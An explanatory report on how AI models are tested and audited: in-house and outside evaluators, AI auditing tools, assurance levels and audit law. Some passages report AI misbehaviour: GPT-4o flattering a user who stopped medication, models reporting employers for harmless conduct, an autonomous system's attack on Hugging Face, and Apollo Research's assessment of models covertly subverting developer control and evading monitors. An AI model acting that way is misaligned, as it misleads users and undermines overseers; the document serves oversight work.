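Most testing probably happens inside the companies that build the models. Their safety staff can test a model while it is still training and get colleagues to change it before anyone outside sees it. Each company pays its safety staff and decides what they may publish.

Developers also bring in outsiders, including red-teamers, who attack particular safeguards. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes evaluation organisations that run their own tests on a model before its release, and other assessors who critique the company's methods, which makes sense when an experiment is too expensive to repeat. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned a copy to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it, and asked outsiders to review the procedure. It changed the procedure in response and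 explained why it did not follow some of their recommendations.

Specialists can help inspect a model without knowing how to build a test. For GPT-5, a panel of experts made up their own biological scenarios, tried them on a version that never refuses, and scored how useful its guidance would be to an expert and to a novice. A pharmacist could do similar work on medicines if a developer asked her.

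OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the results. Assessors sign confidentiality agreements, and the company reviews and approves their publications.

### Independent evaluators

METR runs on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. Most of its reports come from partnerships with developers, but it has also evaluated DeepSeek and Qwen models after release without involvement from the Chinese companies that made them, so those companies could not delay or edit the results.

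Apollo Research looks for models that mislead people in pursuit of a goal. Its *Scheming research* lists an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that covered strategic deception and sabotage. Transluce, the non-profit laboratory that studied how models respond to different users, also investigates manipulation and child safety. Its staff will soon start work inside OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says they will take no payment, but OpenAI will pay for the computing. Anthropic has given a METR team the kind of access an employee has, and is working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)).

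Goodfire is an interpretability company with investors and customers to satisfy. It develops tools for examining and changing what happens inside a model, so it needs white-box access and the scarce skills to use it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Goodfire, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce as the four organisations that will inspect OpenAI's models from within.

METR needs people who can build software tasks, Apollo Research needs people who can invent situations in which a model would gain by lying, and SecureBio needs people who know about viruses. None of them has an obvious reason to employ a pharmacist who knows what patients call their blood thinners.

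### Government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation are publicly funded inspectors that concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks. The EU's AI Office, also publicly funded, enforces the AI Act and gets technical help from METR, a private inspector.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that governments should supervise auditors and leave most of the auditing to private organisations. They think governments would struggle to retain enough specialists and keep up with the industry, and they don't want one institution to control all AI oversight. Several of them work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organisations that might do the auditing, so they are not neutral about who should do it. Their worry about recruitment is still well founded, though Stein and colleagues would give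 public bodies the most sensitive tests.

### Comparison sites, assurers and insurers

Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, runs models on standard exams and publishes the scores. Artificial Analysis, a company, compares models on quality, speed and price. Both can do much of this through programming interfaces that any customer can pay to use, so they can cover many models soon after release. Their results would help the clinic's software firm choose a model, but their tests don't use the firm's leaflets and instructions.

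Commercial assurers work for companies that want a report to show their customers. Schellman, a cybersecurity assessor, now sells accredited AI assessments. The contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI told Curi (*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, 2026) that many evaluations focus on performance and never measure how much a model's responses vary with the prompt. That variation is a large part of what the clinic needs to know.

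An insurer has to pay for the failures it covers, so it has a reason not to pass products too easily. The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers insurance for AI products and has proposed a standard for deciding which ones to cover. Brundage and colleagues expect that insurers could offer better terms to businesses that build on audited models, which would give software firms a financial reason to meet the standard. But an insurer only needs to find the faults it would have to pay for. If its policy excludes medical advice, for example, it has no financial reason to check what a model says about retinoids.

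### Academics, journalists and local testers

Academic auditors mostly work from outside. In Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box*, Danaé Metaxa, who co-wrote a book on the subject, describes an audit as systematically probing a system and measuring its outputs without direct access to its internals. Universities and research grants pay for the work, so academics can study questions that no developer would commission. Academics are often slow, though. For example, the models in Bean and colleagues' trial were old by the time it appeared.

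Journalists can be quicker. In January 2026, the *Guardian* reported that Google's AI summaries had advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat food, which specialists called the opposite of the right advice. It also found misleading summaries about liver blood tests. These examples were enough to get Google to remove some of the summaries, but the newspaper did not measure how often Google's summaries were wrong.

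A hospital employee, such as a pharmacist or a specialist in clinical computing, may also test the finished product on the hospital's own cases. Miriam Vogel, who runs the non-profit EqualAI, points out in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that most people encounter AI through companies that deploy it, such as banks and news organisations, rather than companies that build it. The hospital's tester may be the only person who has checked the particular setup its patients use.

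Many hospitals don't check even software that is simpler than a language model. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues found in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025) that 61% of hospitals using predictive models had checked the models' accuracy on local data, and 44% had checked them for bias. Hospitals with more money were more likely to have done so. Small clinics are presumably even less likely to run these checks.

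### Users acting together

Users who cannot inspect a model alone sometimes find its faults by sharing what they notice. Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) called this "everyday algorithm auditing" in a paper of the same title, which they defined as ordinary users noticing, investigating and trying to understand a system's harmful behaviour while using it. One user spots a problem, others hear about it, they test their guesses together, and the company may then fix it.

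In 2020, for example, Twitter users noticed that the site's photo-cropping software seemed to favour white faces over Black ones in previews. They posted long images with one face at each end to see which the preview would show, and swapped the positions and backgrounds to rule out other explanations. Twitter had tested the software for bias before releasing it and found none. After the complaints, its researchers tested it again and found that it modestly favoured white people and women, and the company largely stopped cropping photos automatically.

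In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon began posting examples of the model's extravagant flattery. In one widely shared conversation, it congratulated someone who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the system prompt on 27 April to reduce the flattery, and began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

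OpenAI's own checks had come close to catching the problem. The company later explained that its standard test results had looked good and that a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but none of the checks OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model tested for flattery, and it went ahead. OpenAI also thought that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the flattery. So users' private ratings of single replies may have helped cause a fault that became obvious once users compared their replies.

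Crowds of users are good at finding visible, strange faults, including ones too rare for a tester to come across. They also bring languages, jobs and habits that a test team would not think of.

Crowds of users are much worse at finding mistakes that look like good answers than at finding obvious ones. A patient who gets the wrong dose in a calm, well-written paragraph sees no mistake to post. Screenshots also can't be used to work out a failure rate, because people don't post the thousands of ordinary replies. Crowds can also be right that something has changed but wrong about the cause. In 2025, some Claude users blamed cost-cutting for problems that Anthropic traced to bugs.

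Many of the faults people find never reach anyone who can fix them. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed borrowing from computer security, which has long had standard ways to report flaws. The paper recommended a common report form, legal protection for people who test in good faith, and a way to send one report to every developer whose model might share the fault. A useful report needs the exact prompt, the model's version and enough detail for someone else to repeat the failure, which most screenshots lack.

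The clinic's assistant would have few users to notice its failures. If 40 clinics each used it for 50 questions a day, a failure that happened once in 10,000 answers would reach one patient about every five days, and that patient would probably not recognise it. A button that sent doubtful conversations to the pharmacist would catch more failures than waiting for patients to complain online, but only those that made patients suspicious.

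### AI systems that inspect other models

Language models can now do some of the testing themselves. Petri, which Anthropic released as free software in October 2025, uses one model to question another and a third to mark the results. Suppose someone at the software firm set it up to test the clinic's assistant:

1. The pharmacist writes an instruction in ordinary English, such as "Play a patient who takes a blood thinner but mentions it only if asked, and see whether the assistant recommends ibuprofen."
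2. An "auditor" model turns this into a scenario and writes the patient's first message. If the assistant tries to use a tool, the auditor can invent what the tool returns.
3. The auditor carries on the conversation over many turns. It can also go back to an earlier point and try a different approach.
4. A "judge" model reads the finished conversation and scores it for the kinds of bad behaviour that the tester has chosen.
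5. A person reads the conversations with the worst scores.

Docent, a tool from Transluce, searches existing conversations. A user loads a set of transcripts and describes what to look for, and a language model reads them all and points to the passages that match. The pharmacist could use it to look for every conversation in which the assistant discussed retinoids without asking about pregnancy, then read those herself.

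For its first large run of Petri, Anthropic gave the software 111 instructions and tried them on 14 models. The run showed that some models attempted to report their supposed employers for wrongdoing even when the conduct was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. People would have needed a long time to write all those conversations by hand.

It is harder to say how much such tools miss. Earlier that year, Anthropic planted ten quirks in a model and set a similar AI tester to look for them, and it found seven. That is encouraging for an inexpensive first search, but a model with a clean report could still have problems that the tester missed. The test also covered only quirks that researchers had thought of, and it did not measure whether the tester could find errors in medical advice.

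These tools most reduce the skill needed to devise and run tests. The pharmacist knows which patients are likely to confuse an assistant, and she could now describe them in a sentence. She would still need a programmer to connect Petri to the firm's finished product, including its system prompt and leaflets, because a test of the model alone would leave out both. She would also need to judge whether the auditor had played a believable patient.

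Someone also has to check the judge. Different models often fail on the same questions, so the judge may make the same mistakes as the assistant and approve its wrong answers. One way to test the judge is to hide known failures among the conversations it reviews. If the pharmacist wrote 20 dangerous replies and the judge flagged all of them, the same arithmetic as for a clean test would put the upper bound on its miss rate at about 14%. Missing one bad answer in seven would be tolerable for a first search, but the calculation applies only to failures like the 20 she wrote. To find other kinds of failure, she would also have to read a random sample of the conversations the judge passed.

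### Too few people

METR cannot hire enough people even though it offers salaries of up to $503,000, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), which relays a Business Insider interview with METR's founder, Beth Barnes. METR had 35 staff in August. Barnes would like it to be many times larger, and says it can raise the money but cannot find the people.

Other evaluators also lack money and equipment. Testers told Axios that they sometimes had days instead of weeks to test a new model, using a connection that limited how much they could send and that they shared with other teams. The head of EquiStamp, an evaluation company, described a request for a harder cybersecurity test. He said that building it responsibly would mean buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

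New laws could make the shortage worse. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, describes a Massachusetts bill that would require yearly audits of whether developers follow their own safety practices, and independent evaluations of catastrophic risks about every four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a project at OpenAI that will occupy six people for four months. If each evaluation under the bill took as much work, every developer would need six evaluators year-round. Five developers would need 30, nearly METR's entire staff, not counting the people needed for the yearly audits.

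Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician and AI auditor, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise in every role on the development team, because if a role is missing from the audit team, "then that role can't be audited". He also thinks auditors mainly need access to people, because being given a million documents is as useless to them as being given none.

Chiodo's rule is sensible for an audit of how a company works, because someone who has never prepared training data will find it hard to tell whether others did it carefully. The rule is too strict for someone who wants to know only how a product behaves, since the pharmacist can recognise a dangerous answer without knowing who caused it. It can also be too lenient. If the software firm has two programmers and no pharmacist, a team that matched it exactly would also lack a pharmacist and overlook the same mistakes. For audits of the largest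 developers, Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations that lack some of the necessary skills could subcontract or form consortia.

Several proposals aim to show customers which inspectors are competent:

- Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme with several levels and separate endorsements for specialities. A non-profit body would supervise the auditors and could take their accreditation away, much as one supervises American financial auditors.
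- Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single organisation to accredit evaluators and also fund them, so that developers would no longer choose who assesses them.
- A California bill, AB 1405, would make AI auditors enrol with the state before carrying out certain audits. The California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis says that the state would publish information about them and give people a way to report misconduct.

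Accreditation would help the clinic tell a competent assessor from one who only seems competent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, discusses who audits the auditors, though she runs a company that sells accredited assessments and would benefit from demand for them. Accreditation does not itself train anyone, and a strict scheme might at first reduce the number of people allowed to do the work. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, teaches some of the skills auditors need, but Irwin warns that training enough people may take longer than many expect. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are drafting a federal bill that would have the government do some inspections while private organisations grow.

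More inspectors might still not check what matters to patients. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public.

### Whom the clinic could ask

The clinic's question is whether this assistant, with its leaflets and instructions, gives its patients safe answers. The available inspectors would help with different parts of it:

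| Inspector | What the clinic could learn | Cost to the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| METR, Apollo Research or a government institute | Whether the underlying model has dangerous abilities or tends to deceive | Nothing for published reports, but it could not expect to commission one |
| Epoch AI or Artificial Analysis | How the underlying model compares with others on standard tests | Little or nothing |
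| An interpretability firm | Possible causes of a known fault | Specialist fees, and the provider would have to open up the model |
| A commercial assurer | Whether the software firm meets a stated standard | The firm pays, and may raise its price |
| Academics or journalists | Whether similar products have failed | Nothing, but they choose the subject |
| A pharmacist working with the firm | How the finished assistant answers patients' questions | Several hours of her time |

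Only the last row addresses the question directly, and the clinic could lower its cost by sharing it with others. Suppose the firm's 40 customers each contributed 75 real questions, with names removed, and jointly hired a pharmacist to mark the answers. At a minute each, the 3,000 answers would take her 50 hours. At an invented rate of £40 an hour, that comes to £2,000, or £50 per clinic. If every answer was good, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.1%. A clinic that spent its £50 on testing alone could have 75 answers marked, and its upper bound would be about 4% even if all of them were good.

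The lower bound would apply to the 40 clinics' patients as a group. A clinic whose patients mostly write in Portuguese would have supplied only 75 of the questions, and should still test some questions of its own. The clinics would also have to use the same version of the assistant. If the firm had given each clinic's assistant different instructions and leaflets, the pharmacist would have tested 40 slightly different products with 75 questions each.

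## What an independent audit establishes

If the firm's 40 customers hired a pharmacist to mark 3,000 answers, they would learn a lot about the assistant, but they could not honestly tell patients that an independent auditor had approved it. Brochures often use "evaluation", "assessment" and "audit" interchangeably, although the three can support quite different conclusions.

### Evaluations, assessments and audits

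An evaluation is a particular test or measurement, such as putting 300 questions to the assistant. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true. If the software firm says the assistant uses the current warfarin leaflet, the pharmacist can verify this by checking the date on the firm's copy. Brundage and colleagues call any activity that involves evaluation or verification an assessment. An audit is a more demanding kind of assessment, in which a qualified person systematically examines an organisation's records, activities, technology and claims so that she can assure others that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard.

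Suppose the firm claims to test every update before patients see it. Testing today's assistant would not show whether this is true. An auditor could take the firm's list of last year's 40 updates, pick ten at random and ask for the test records. If the firm had skipped the tests on four of the 40, her chance of picking none of those four would be

(36/40) × (35/39) × … × (27/31) ≈ 0.30

So she would have a 30% chance of finding nothing wrong, even if the firm's list was complete and its records were genuine.

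It also matters who does the checking. The firm's tests of its own assistant are first-party checks. The pharmacist's tests are second-party checks, because she works for a customer. A third-party check comes from someone who is neither the developer nor a customer, though the developer may pay for it. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies know the most about their systems but have a conflict of interest, while outsiders, who may have no such conflict, usually know too little. They want third-party auditors to get deep, secure access to information that companies don't publish.

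An auditor also needs a claim that evidence could disprove. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants each safety claim to be specific enough to test and to state which risks it covers, when it applies and what it assumes. "Version 12 asks about pregnancy in at least 99% of first replies to questions about retinoids in English" would come much closer to this standard than "Our assistant is safe", which is too vague to qualify. A company can combine such specific claims into a safety case, an argument that it is adequately managing the risks of an activity.

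The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body whose members develop leading models, describes three ways to confirm a company's own work. An assessor can rerun the tests, review whether they measure the right thing, or examine whether the results justify the company's conclusion. For the claim about retinoids, she might rerun the firm's questions and get the same score, then notice that every question named retinoids, whereas patients usually write "my acne tablets". Reviewing the questions would reveal that problem, but she would probably have to rerun them to catch a mistake in how the firm added up the scores.

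### Why audit a whole company

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine companies as well as models. They warn against "abstraction errors", in which people test one part of a system and draw conclusions about the whole. In their view, risk comes from the way digital systems, computing hardware and governance interact. A model could pass every test of its answers and still be dangerous if a thief could copy its weights from a badly protected server and remove the safeguards.

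A company may also use a model internally long before releasing it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. According to Apollo Research, the problem arose well before the final version of the model, so testing that version could not have caught it. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model and what staff do when they see something worrying.

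Procedures affect ordinary customers too. Claude's faults in August and September 2025 came from misdirected requests, a wrong setting and a compiler bug. An evaluator who ran the same weights on her own equipment would have found nothing wrong. An auditor who examined how Anthropic tested changes might have noticed that its tests were not sensitive enough, which Anthropic's engineers had missed.

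Brundage and colleagues want these audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. That is a lot of work for an already understaffed field. They acknowledge that audits will always have costs, and that poor ones could turn into box-ticking.

### Four levels of assurance

An auditor who receives a company's test results can accept them, rerun some of them, or try to find out whether anyone removed the bad ones. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much the auditor took on trust. The AALs describe confidence in a conclusion, unlike the access levels AL1 to AL3, which describe what an inspector receives.

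| | What the auditor takes on trust | What she can conclude | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1** | Much of what the company tells her | Mainly how a particular system behaves | Yes, this is the best of current practice |
| **AAL-2** | Less, because she sees more unpublished information | More about risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| **AAL-3** | Less again, because she checks more claims directly | The same kinds of thing, with more confidence | No |
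| **AAL-4** | Nothing that would let the company deceive her in an important way | That the company has not materially deceived her | No |

Suppose a provider claims that it tested a model for dangerous medical advice and fixed every serious fault it found. At the lowest level, an auditor might read the results and run some of her own tests, while trusting that the provider had shown her all the results and would give customers the same model. With AAL-2 access, she might also interview the testers and compare their accounts with internal records. For AAL-4, she would have to establish that nobody in the company was hiding a bad result.

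The highest level is out of reach partly because an auditor cannot prove that there are no other files, however many she sees. She could look for computing time that the company's listed projects did not explain, but she would need a way to check the computing records. The company would also have to expose its most sensitive information, and the tools that let outsiders analyse secrets without copying them are still immature. Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and call for research and early trials to make them so.

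Today's audits are much better at catching mistakes and exaggerations than at catching a company determined to deceive. They are still useful, because a company can easily mislead its customers without meaning to.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations that will work inside the company as "embedded assessors". The table draws on Transluce's account of its terms and on OpenAI's announcement. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement at length. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved at some point in its training.

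| Assessor | Question | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developer's intentions, and would OpenAI's safeguards detect it? | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internals reveal about its training and faults? | Model internals, which it analyses with its own software |
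| METR | Did OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run produce bad behaviour that its tests and monitors missed? | Checkpoints, records of what the model did in training and tests, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks? | A handful of models with their unedited reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents |

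Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's staff will have six weeks from early December, with a fuller assessment planned for early 2027. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Goodfire will send interpretability researchers. METR can set its own priorities within the training run OpenAI has chosen, and has a preliminary agreement to also assess OpenAI's monitoring.

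Not all four agreements are for audits. Transluce will mostly examine tests that OpenAI has already designed, though it can also use some of its own. METR will run its own searches and experiments. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make models safer. That could do a lot of good even if the public gets no verdict from it, but Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. The Frontier Model Forum calls this kind of work "supplementation", because the outsiders add to a company's expertise more than they check its claims.

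Apollo Research's assignment is the closest to an audit of a safety case. It will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's control.
2. Strong tests do not lead models to attempt subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because an absence of recorded attempts would be much less reassuring if OpenAI could not detect the relevant reasoning. A single clear attempt would refute the third claim, but finding none in a sample would not prove it. If the assessors read 3,000 randomly chosen records of internal use and found no attempts, the 3/n rule would only put the upper bound on the rate of attempts at 0.1%, or about 1,000 in a million records.

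An audit's conclusions may also be narrow. Alex Meinke, Apollo Research's head of research, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one ...", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. Even an entirely favourable report on that part would provide little evidence about OpenAI's other models.

### What the assessors may publish

Apollo Research plans two public reports, one on training incentives and the other on tests, internal use and detection. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. A reader might therefore learn that a claim failed without seeing the evidence, and would have to decide how much to trust Apollo's judgement.

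Apollo Research could publish what an employee told its assessors, such as an engineer's statement that her team had skipped a test, only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or the assessors established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo Research could disclose the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also lets the company withhold confirmation of a true statement that nobody can prove any other way.

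Transluce controls what its report says, with two restrictions. OpenAI can see the report before publication and request redactions of intellectual property and other unpublished information. Transluce also may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. Outsiders have the least chance of testing these models. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access and redactions.

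Goodfire will publish findings as its work progresses. OpenAI's principles for outside assessments, which Constantin describes, give developers time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This is sensible when a finding could help an attacker, but customers would keep using the faulty product in the meantime.

Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for evaluators' work, so that readers can judge its independence. A common minimum is useful because two reports can both be called independent even if one team chose its own tests and the other could see only what the company selected. Transluce has also promised to report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. If it asked for 20 sets of tests and received 12, for instance, readers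 would know that a clean result covered only the 12.

### Less than an employee's access

The agreements offer much less than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to independent evaluators on 12 September. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that, although it will see internal information that outside evaluators generally have not seen before.

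Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to OpenAI's employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo Research's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee with a serious concern might well decide not to contact the assessors.

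OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims. Both sides could be right, because an assessor may not need every employee's messages to answer a narrow question about one training run but would need much broader access to find problems nobody had thought to ask about.

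Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but says it does not meet Altman's pledge. He thinks it may well satisfy OpenAI's separate commitments under an agreement called the White House Accord. Before OpenAI announced the terms, Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight in decisions. EconoTimes reports that Apollo Research has said the pilot falls short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

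The pilot probably falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2 on Brundage and colleagues' scale. The assessors will see records that most outsiders never see, but they will examine selected parts of the company and rely on OpenAI to tell them what else exists.

### Laws that create demand for audits

Developers can withdraw from voluntary arrangements, so some lawmakers want to make outside checks compulsory. In 2026 Illinois passed SB 315, which will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. It is the first state law of its kind, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

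Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice must usually bring in independent evaluators for their riskiest models. This mostly creates demand for people who test models, whereas an annual audit could also examine whether a company does what it says.

The Massachusetts bill would require both yearly audits and independent evaluations. The audits would check developers against their own safety practices, so a company that promises very little could pass easily. The evaluations would partly make up for this weakness, since evaluators could find a danger that the company had made no promises about.

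The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* surveys American proposals from state and federal lawmakers, the executive branch and industry. In a companion article, the Center for Democracy and Technology, which works on technology and civil rights, describes several designs:

- independent audits of particular uses of AI
- private organisations that certify models against specific claims or requirements
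- a single independent or semi-independent body that does the testing
- a government body that approves systems before release
- outside assessors who work inside AI companies

Audits of particular uses come closest to what the clinic needs, but they can have little effect. In 2021, New York City passed a law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. The Center for Democracy and Technology cites research suggesting that the law's scope was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A medical law could fail in the same way. If it covered only software that "makes a diagnosis", the clinic's software firm could avoid an audit by saying that its assistant only provides information about medicines.

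### Whether audits answer users' questions

It would be convenient for the clinic if an audit of the model's provider could settle whether to use the assistant. The reasoning might go like this:

1. Independent auditors found that the provider's safety claims were true.
2. The assistant runs on the provider's model.
3. So the assistant is safe for patients.

An audit can confirm a provider's claims about a model without showing that the model is suitable for a particular use. The claims may concern cyberattacks or deception, and the auditors probably did not test the model with the software firm's instructions and leaflets. Similarly, an inspection of a drug factory can show that its warfarin tablets contain the right dose, but not that a particular patient should take them.

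Companies mostly invite assessors to look at severe risks. OpenAI describes third-party assessments as ways to confirm or add evidence to claims about "critical safety capabilities and mitigations". The Frontier Model Forum's report excludes general performance, and one of its main examples is whether a model could help someone make biological weapons.

This focus makes the Center for Democracy and Technology's warning about neglected harms more pressing. Millions of people ask chatbots about their health, so small errors, such as a wrong answer about paracetamol, could add up to a great deal of harm, even though each one looks far less serious than a biological weapon. A favourable audit could even make things worse if it led customers to do less testing of their own.

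Brundage and colleagues offer some replies to this worry in their proposal. They define unintended behaviour to include errors that harm users, and they give false medical information as an example of a failure that developers need to prevent. They also argue that fixing a problem in a model improves all the products that depend on it. If a provider reduced its model's errors about drug interactions, the clinic's assistant would probably benefit even if the auditors had never heard of it. Shared audits would also save small organisations from investigating every provider themselves.

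Specialists also have good reason to concentrate on severe risks. The clinic's pharmacist can test a model for bad advice about retinoids, but she cannot find out whether it would help an attacker shut down a hospital's computers. Such an attack would also harm patients, including those at clinics that don't use AI.

Audits of whole companies could also cover some things that the clinic cannot test for itself. Patients will send the assistant private information, which may pass through the provider's computers. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the risk that someone steals user data. An auditor could also check whether the provider tells its customers about changes to the model, and whether its published test scores match its internal records.

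These replies only partly answer the objection. Brundage and colleagues focus on companies that train frontier models or significantly extend what they can do, so their audits would probably not cover a small firm that adds some leaflets and a system prompt. They accept that society will also need assessments of particular uses in high-risk settings. They add that an audit of a company further down the supply chain would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the model it builds on, so the clinic would ideally have both audits.

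An audit for the clinic could be modest. The firm might claim that at most 1% of the assistant's answers are unacceptable, that it tests every update before release, and that it replaces outdated leaflets within a week. An auditor with a pharmacist on her team could mark 300 randomly chosen answers, inspect the records of some updates, and compare the dates on the leaflets with those on the publishers' websites. OpenAI recommends that evaluators explain in their reports which claim the test was designed to support. Such an explanation would stop the firm from advertising a test of 300 answers as proof that its assistant never makes mistakes.

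### When a conclusion expires

However good an audit is, somebody may change the system the next day. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when an important condition is no longer met. The clinic's auditor might write that her finding about the assistant's answers applies to version 12, with a named model and the system prompt and leaflets in use on 1 March. If the firm switched models on 2 March, the clinic would know that it needed new evidence about the answers, though a finding that the firm tests its updates might still hold.

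An annual audit is too infrequent to keep up with some services. Chauvin and colleagues, who monitored commercial services for changes, detected about 2.2 likely changes per service per year at one provider. If changes happen at random at a steady rate r, the chance of having none in t years is

e^(−rt)

With r = 2.2, the chance that a service is still unchanged is e^(−1.1), or about 33%, after six months and about 11% after a year. Half of such services would change within about four months, the length of Apollo Research's whole assignment at OpenAI. Many changes are harmless, and the rate for another provider could be quite different, but a customer who reads a year-old audit should assume that it describes an earlier version until she learns otherwise.

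Brundage and colleagues propose that how often something is checked should depend on how quickly it changes. Auditors would periodically examine in depth what changes slowly, such as a company's governance and safety culture. A major release or a serious incident would trigger a new review. Software would continuously monitor what changes fastest, including API behaviour and system configuration. Under this arrangement, a yearly audit like the one in Illinois could work well for a company's procedures, but somebody would still have to monitor its models between audits.

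The software firm could have a program ask the clinic's assistant 50 questions every night. Suppose a new fault spoiled 0.8% of answers at random. The chance of seeing at least one bad answer would be 1 − 0.992^50, or about 33%, on the first night and about 94% by the end of a week. An audit the month before could not have caught the fault, because the fault did not exist yet.

Monitoring the assistant with nightly questions would catch only the kinds of fault the questions covered. Someone would also have to mark 350 answers a week, which would take the pharmacist nearly six hours. A language model could do most of the marking, but it might overlook the same mistakes as the assistant. The firm could save the pharmacist time by having software report only the answers that had changed since the previous night, but random sampling would change the wording of many answers even if the assistant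 itself had not changed. She would then have to decide which changes mattered, and she would never see a dangerous answer that stayed the same.

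## When it is reasonable to rely on someone else's check

Suppose the clinic receives two reports on version 12 of its assistant. In the first, which the software firm paid for, the author found the assistant "suitable for patient use". In the second, a pharmacist at the local hospital says that it sometimes gets children's doses wrong. The clinic's staff have no time to repeat either set of tests, so they must decide whom to believe. Philosophers have studied this problem in general, and much of their advice applies to judging people who inspect language models.

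### Second-hand reasons

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued against the idea that a rational person needs her own evidence for what she believes. One of his examples is a physics paper with 99 authors. No single author could have done the whole experiment or vouched for every part of it, so if knowledge required having all the evidence oneself, none of them would know whether their own result was true. Hardwig proposed a more generous principle:

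If A has good reasons to believe that B has good reasons to believe p, then A has good reasons to believe p.

The hospital pharmacist has reason to believe that the assistant gets some children's doses wrong because she read its replies. The clinic has reason to believe it because of facts about her, such as her training and the care she took. Hardwig thought that deferring to someone like her could be more rational than thinking for oneself, because a person who insisted on checking everything would end up with crude and poorly tested beliefs.

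A check often depends on several parties, and each one adds a chance of error. The clinic might rely on an auditor, who relies on the firm's records, and the firm relies on the provider's word about which model the provider is serving. If each of these three is reliable 90% of the time, and their failures are unrelated, all three are reliable about 73% of the time (0.9³).

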